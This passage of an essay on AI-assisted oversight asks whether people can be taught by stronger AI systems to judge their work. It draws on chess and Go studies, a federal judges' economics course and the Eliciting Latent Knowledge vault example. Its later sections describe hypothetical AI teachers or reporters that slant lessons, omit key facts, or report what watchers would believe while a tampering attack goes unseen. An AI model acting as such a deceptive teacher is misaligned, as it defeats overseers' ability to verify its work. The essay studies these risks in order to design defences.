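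Kim and colleagues suggest testing whether the user has learned something by asking her to predict the model's judgements on new examples. Suppose a model grades essays, and in conversation she discovers that it gives higher grades to flowery writing. She then reads 50 new essays and predicts which ones the model will grade highly. If she gets 40 right, up from 30 before the conversation, she has learned something about the model from it. The essays don't need correct grades, because her predictions are compared only with the model's grades.

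When the aim is to teach a judge how a model behaves, the right measure is how closely her answers match the model's, provided she doesn't mistake matching the model for being right. A judge who knows that a model favours flowery essays can discount its praise of them. This kind of knowledge is close to what the EU's AI Act requires of overseers, who must understand a system's capacities and limits. But it won't help her check a proof that the system has written.

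Kim and colleagues do not test the proposal experimentally, and they describe several obstacles to doing so. Each user's replies change the conversation, so researchers can't easily repeat it or compare two methods fairly. Models can stand in for users in early tests, but the goal is to teach real people. Models also often can't explain why they behave as they do, much as a fluent speaker may be unable to state the rules of her own grammar.

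The method also needs a cooperative model. Kim and colleagues say that inspecting a model's internals may be better for high-stakes uses where the model might be deceptive. They suggest combining the two approaches by altering a model's internals while it explains what has changed. The researchers would know what they had altered, so they could check the model's explanation.

### Grandmasters as pupils

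Some of the best evidence that people can learn from a more capable system comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that Google DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero used and human players did not. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without human knowledge of the game, and it can't explain its moves in words.

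The researchers represented an idea as a direction in AlphaZero's internal activity. To find one, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred in a position with weaker lines it had considered, and searched for a simple direction along which the preferred line always scored higher. Most of what such a search finds is familiar or useless, so they applied two filters. The first tested whether an idea could be taught to another AI agent that lacked it. They kept the idea only if the agent learned to play the relevant positions faster after seeing examples. The second required the idea to contain information that was present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games.

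In one example, White has a queen and rooks aimed at a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen so it can slowly regroup on the other side of the board. This eases the pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

Four leading grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first solved puzzles based on such ideas. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and finally tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives their scores:

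| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four improved without any verbal explanation, which suggests that they could learn at least some of AlphaZero's ideas. But the gains were small in absolute terms. A rise from 38 to 44 per cent, for example, is one more right answer out of 16. The study also only compared four players before and after a lesson, so practice or an easier second set of puzzles could explain some or all of the improvement. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary and a proof of concept.

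The scores count how often a grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. In chess, this is a reasonable stand-in for choosing a good move, because such programs have proved their strength by beating the best players. A judge who learned to agree with an AI system about contract law would have no such evidence that the system was right.

### Go after AlphaGo

Many more people have learned from superhuman Go programs. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, and strong programs became available to other players over the next year or so. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. It used KataGo, a superhuman program, to estimate how much each move raised or lowered the player's chance of winning compared with the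 program's own choice.

The quality of professional play had hardly changed in 66 years. It rose sharply after 2016.

Players might have memorised the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues looked at cases where memory would not have helped. About 60 per cent of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these moves improved too. Moves after the twentieth also improved, and by that point 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before. The same was true of moves made just after an opponent had departed from the program's recommendations.

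Players also became better at innovating. Before 2016, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on the researchers' quality index, after adjustment for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the difference was only 0.09 points.

*Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that gives stronger evidence than the timing alone that the new programs caused players to improve. Go players serving in the South Korean army, who had no access to the programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. It also cites Choi and colleagues, who found that move quality rose by about two percentage points within two years of a free program's release in 2017, and that younger players gained much more than older ones.

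The players were still far below their teachers. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a later version of the program, reached 5,185. By the standard formula, a human 1,285 points behind would win about one game in 1,600. People can evidently learn from a system far above them, but they shouldn't expect to catch up with it. Such lessons might therefore be enough if judges only had to reach some fixed level, but not if they had to equal the system.

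Nobody had trained the Go programs to teach. Professionals had strong reasons to study them and years to do it, and the programs could show them after every move how their chances had changed. Each game of Go also ends with an undisputed winner, so players could find out whether a new idea worked. An AI system that taught people to assess safety research could rarely give them feedback like that.

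### Taught people as judges

Trials of ordinary AI tutoring have had mixed results. The trials with the Turkish pupils and the champion debaters tested how well people did a task rather than how well they checked someone else's work.

*Beyond Scores* (2026) comes closer, because its participants were trainee teachers learning to assess pupils' work with the help of an AI tool. Some received the tool's assessments with full explanations, and others received less explanation. Both groups' typical errors fell between the first test and the last, but the group with full explanations improved more and made fewer very large mistakes. The explanations may have helped by breaking an overall judgement into specific things to look for, such as whether a pupil lacked some earlier piece of knowledge. The improvement counts as learning only if the trainees took the last test without the tool. The trainees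 also knew more than the schoolchildren they were judging.

None of these studies taught people and then tested them as judges of a more capable system. Kirchner's participants judged a model's solutions without any lessons, and Schut's grandmasters solved puzzles after their lessons instead of judging AlphaZero's play.

An experiment that combined the two would not have to be very large. Researchers could randomly assign people to a lesson from an AI system trained to teach, an ordinary textbook lesson of the same length, or no lesson. Each person would then judge one debate between two strong models on a new question from the same field, with no further help from the teacher. If 60 per cent of verdicts were correct with no lesson and 75 per cent with the AI lesson, about 150 people in each group would give the researchers an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a smaller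 advantage over the textbook, such as 75 per cent compared with 70, would take about 1,250 people in each group.

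## How can we tell whether a judge has been taught or merely persuaded?

A judge who gives more right answers after a lesson may have learned something about the subject, or she may only have become more willing to agree with her teacher. Both kinds of judge get the same score as long as the teacher is right. When the teacher is wrong, a judge who has learned may notice the mistake, but one who has only come to agree will approve it, and other people will mistake her approval for an independent check.

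Even with an honest teacher, some of what a system knows may be too hard to turn into lessons, and people take time to learn.

### Knowledge that may not fit into a lesson

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, describes an imaginary AI system that runs a vault to protect a diamond. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and it picks actions that it predicts will produce images people like. Some of these actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. People who see a diamond on the screen will approve whether or not the real one is still there.

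One remedy is for AI helpers to teach people by running experiments and explaining the results until the people understand the vault as well as the system does. Even if debate or amplification has made these helpers honest, as Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument, the plan can still fail. The system acquired its knowledge through gradient descent, which adjusts a model's internal numbers step by step to reduce its errors. Nothing in that process keeps the knowledge in a form that people can follow. The helpers have to reach the same knowledge through hypotheses, experiments and arguments, which might take far more computing. For example, training a model to explain why a protein folds as it does could take much more computing than training a better AlphaFold, which only has to predict the shape.

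Suppose the vault system cost $10 million to train, and helpers able to explain everything it knows would cost $1 billion. A developer with $2 million left for teaching people could cover only part of what the system knows. The system might then use something they weren't taught, such as an obscure fact about transistors that lets it corrupt a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to a person.

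This argument concerns the worst case, since Christiano and colleagues reject a plan as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, whether or not that case is likely. In many subjects, ideas may be easy to explain. The chess grandmasters, for example, picked up some of AlphaZero's ideas from a set of puzzles. Christiano and colleagues also see some hope, because people may recognise an idea much faster than they could have discovered it. If aliens gave us the code that runs our universe, we might need only a few years to see how it corresponds to ordinary objects, even if finding the code ourselves would have taken tens of thousands. But their report has no method that would make this work for every model.

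The judge may not need to be taught everything, either. She understands what it means for the diamond to be in the room. If the system would tell her honestly whether it is there, she wouldn't need to learn the physics of transistors.

### Learning at a steady pace

Suppose a system and a judge can both do tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The length of task the system can do doubles every four months, while the judge's grows by eight hours every four months. After t months,

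system = 8 × 2^(t ÷ 4) hours, and judge = 8 + 2t hours.

| Months | System | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 4 | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 12 | 64 hours | 32 hours |
| 24 | 512 hours | 56 hours |
| 36 | 4,096 hours | 80 hours |

Even with better teaching, the system would soon overtake the judge. If she learned twice as fast, this would happen in the eleventh month instead of after the fourth. If she learned ten times as fast, it would happen just before the end of the second year.

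However, these figures measure the ability to produce work, which a judge may not need. In the theory of cross-examination, doubling the size of a computation adds one bit to what the judge must read, so the nine doublings in the table would add nine bits. She doesn't have to match the system's speed, its memory or the length of its work.

She does have to keep up with the ideas that appear in the final sub-questions and see whether the smaller claims settle the larger one. How hard this is depends on how quickly new ideas arrive. If every doubling brought five new ideas, she would have to learn 15 a year, which a diligent person might manage. If the number of new ideas also doubled each time, she would have to learn 2,555 over the nine doublings. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth.

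Above all, a judge's awareness of her own limits has to keep pace with the systems she judges. A judge who knows she has fallen behind can decline to rule, though some correct answers will be lost. If she doesn't know, she will keep approving work she can't check. Christiano and colleagues worry that judges may get little warning that they have fallen behind, because a method that relies on systems being unable to outsmart people could break down quickly once they can.

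### An economics course for judges

A teacher may also change what a judge wants to conclude. The best evidence comes from an economics course that American federal judges took between 1976 and 1998. Henry Manne, a legal scholar, organised it through his Law and Economics Center. Judges stayed free at a beachside hotel for about two weeks, and corporations and pro-business foundations paid for much of the course. By 1990 about 40 per cent of federal judges had attended.

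Critics called the seminars propaganda, according to The Intercept (2018), while Manne said they only introduced judges to the complex economic issues they faced in court. Most of the judges the Washington Post quoted at the time said they hadn't known about the corporate sponsorship and that it wouldn't affect their decisions.

The course, at least, probably did affect them. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) examined about 200,000 appeals court cases and a million criminal sentences. Judges who chose to attend differed from those who never did, so simply comparing the two groups would mislead. But the course was often full and places went to whoever applied first, so the year a judge attended was partly luck. The researchers therefore looked at how each judge's decisions changed after the course, compared with colleagues on the same court who attended in other years.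 Courts assign cases more or less at random, so the trained judges weren't simply getting different cases.

| Outcome | Change after the course |
|---|---|
| Economic language in written opinions | up 0.3 standard deviations |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | up about 16 percentage points |
| Prison sentences for non-drug crimes | up 8 percentage points |
| Prison sentences for drug crimes | up 4 percentage points, not significant |

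The last two rows may reflect the teachers' own views. The economist Milton Friedman, who wanted to legalise drugs, lectured on the course. Judges who heard him may have adopted his opinion, or they may have reasoned for themselves that deterrence matters less for victimless crimes. The difference between 8 and 4 points could also be due to chance.

Ash and colleagues also calculate a persuasion rate, a measure that researchers use for political advertising and news. Before the course, judges gave conservative votes in 46 per cent of economic cases, and on the most cautious estimate the course added 5 points. The rate is

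5 ÷ (100 − 46) ≈ 9%,

so the course turned about nine in every hundred votes that would otherwise not have been conservative. For comparison, an earlier study put Fox News's effect on Republican voting at 11.6 per cent.

This design can show that a course changed rulings, though not beyond doubt. In the main analysis, judges' votes on the agencies were already shifting in the three years before they attended, so some may have enrolled because their views were changing. This early shift disappeared in several alternative versions of the analysis. The results also cover only judges who wanted to attend and the first few years after the course. Ash and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the paper that trained judges were more lenient in antitrust cases, but in the later version they describe those results as mixed.

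The study design can't show whether the new rulings were better, because no one knows how often a court should rule against the Environmental Protection Agency. A few clues suggest the judges' technical skills changed less than their votes. Ruth Bader Ginsburg thanked the course for "lifting the veil on such mysteries as regression analyses", but judges who attended used no more statistical language afterwards, and possibly less. Other judges didn't cite their opinions more often either. These are rough measures, since a judge can understand a regression without writing about it.

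The course contained nothing outside mainstream economics, so checking the lectures for errors would have found little. It had lecturers from the left, including Paul Samuelson, but a former director recalled that Samuelson usually talked about personal investment. Another instructor said that liberal economists got topics far from their own fields. A teacher can evidently slant a course by choosing who covers what, even if every sentence in it is true.

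### Did the training reduce mistakes?

Baye and Wright (2011), in *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?*, looked for an improvement in the quality of judges' decisions. They collected 714 decisions in antitrust cases, which concern monopolies, mergers and price-fixing, and counted how often a party appealed. An appeal costs money, and the parties usually have economists to advise them, so an appeal suggests that someone well informed thinks the judge made a mistake.

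Parties appealed 22.7 per cent of decisions by judges who had taken economics training at Manne's centre and 35.5 per cent of decisions by judges who had not. More than half of this gap comes from 73 decisions by administrative judges who hear cases for the Federal Trade Commission. None of these judges had the training, and parties appealed 92 per cent of their decisions, probably because of how the commission works. Without those 73 decisions, the appeal rate for untrained judges falls to about 28 per cent.

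After adjusting for the court, the plaintiff and the type of case, Baye and Wright found that parties appealed trained judges' decisions about 10 percentage points less often in simple cases. In most versions of the analysis, this difference is statistically significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level. In complex cases, where the decision contained terms such as "regression" or "econometrics", they found no benefit, although the estimate is too imprecise to exclude one. Those are the cases in which a judge has to choose between rival experts' technical arguments, as she would in a debate between AI systems.

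Judges chose whether to train, so those who did may already have been more curious or more able. Baye and Wright adjusted for political party, antitrust experience and higher degrees, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Appeals are also a weak measure of error because some appeals judges had taken Manne's course themselves. According to Ash and colleagues, by the late 1990s about half of all appeals court cases had at least one graduate of the course on the panel. A losing party might expect such a panel to accept a ruling that followed the course's reasoning, and so decide not to pay for an appeal, even if the ruling was wrong.

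### A test for learning

A better test needs right answers from outside the course. Suppose a company that sells software to landlords builds an AI system to teach tenants about leases. Researchers could test it like this:

1. Property lawyers who haven't seen the lessons write new claims about leases and settle which are true. For half of the claims, the right answer suits landlords. For the other half, it suits tenants.
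2. The researchers assign people at random to a lesson from this system, a lesson from a rival system that a tenants' association has built, or no lesson.
3. A month later, everyone judges the claims with no help.

New claims rule out memorised answers, and the lawyers' independence keeps the researchers from mistaking agreement with the teacher for knowledge. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an experiment by Warren and colleagues that met both conditions. People learned to predict blood alcohol levels, and a standard formula supplied the answers. On new cases, those who had learned from examples of what would have changed the result were right 63.6 per cent of the time, compared with 61.4 per cent for those given explanations of causes and 59.0 per cent for the comparison group. The gain from explanations can therefore be small even in a fair test.

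The judge has to be tested without the teacher's help, because seeing an explanation can increase trust without adding knowledge. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on an AI system's predictions but did not clearly make their decisions more accurate. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones.

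The month's delay rules out an effect that lasts only while the teacher's phrases are fresh, but not lasting persuasion. Among the federal judges, the economic language seems to have faded over the years more than the change in votes against agencies did, although the study offers only weak evidence about long-term effects.

Claims that go against the teacher's interest do most to separate learning from persuasion. Here are four imaginary tenants' scores:

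| Tenant | Right answer suits landlords | Right answer suits tenants | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any lesson | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Taught | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Persuaded | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Made suspicious | 30% | 90% | 60% |

If the test had contained only claims of the first kind, the persuaded tenant would have seemed to learn the most. Because it has both kinds, a rise in the average score indicates learning, and a gap between the two scores indicates a slant. A real tenant may show both. Scores of 85 and 65 per cent would mean she had learned as much as the taught tenant but also leaned towards the landlord.

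Training people to resist AI systems can make them like the suspicious tenant. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people played the part of a language model in training, which made them harder to persuade in both ethical and unethical scenarios. A test that used only false claims would have made the training look like a complete success.

Adding a rival teacher shows whether pupils' answers depend on who taught them. If the two groups' majorities disagree on 30 per cent of the claims, one majority must be wrong on each of those claims, so their error rates average at least 15 per cent. This calculation doesn't need an answer key, so researchers can also use it on unsettled questions. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both systems may have learned the same mistake. The rival also has to teach the same topics. A lecture by Samuelson on investment, for example, was no check on what his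 colleagues taught about regulation.

### What a clever teacher could still get past

The test mostly uses questions whose answers people know, and a system might teach honestly about those and misleadingly about everything else. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this problem with the vault example. Suppose developers train a part of the system, called the reporter, to answer questions about what is happening. One possible reporter answers from the system's own information, while another gives the answer that a person watching the camera would believe. Their answers are identical whenever people can tell what happened, so developers can't learn which reporter they have by training on those cases.

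One could reply by including claims that somebody will settle later, as Goldman suggested with his eclipse example. For instance, tenants might judge how a court will rule next year. A teacher that couldn't predict which claims would be settled would take a risk by slanting any of them. But some claims will never be settled, and a capable system may be able to guess which ones.

Christiano and colleagues considered a related trick, in which one person secretly tampers with the vault and records the truth while others watch. A reporter that only repeated the watchers' beliefs would fail. But a reporter that reasoned as well as anyone can with human concepts could pass, and it would still not report an attack that depended on physics no human knows.

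The teacher could also leave something out. If the landlords' system never mentions that two clauses that are harmless separately can be ruinous together, the test will reveal the omission only if the lawyers thought to ask about it. Researchers could let the rival system propose some of the questions, since it gains by finding what the other left out.

We can identify claims against the teacher's interest only if we know what that interest is. A company that sells to landlords has an obvious one, and Manne's sponsors gave critics a good idea of where to look for a slant. Even the developers of an AI system may not know its aims. They could start with claims about how reliable the system is and how much access people should give it, but they would miss a slant on a subject they hadn't considered.

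Repeated use would weaken the test as well. If developers retrain the teacher every time its pupils fail, they reward whatever helps pupils pass, including tricks that exploit the particular lawyers who write the claims. They would need to keep some lawyers and some rival teachers out of training, and test with them so rarely that the system can't adapt to them.
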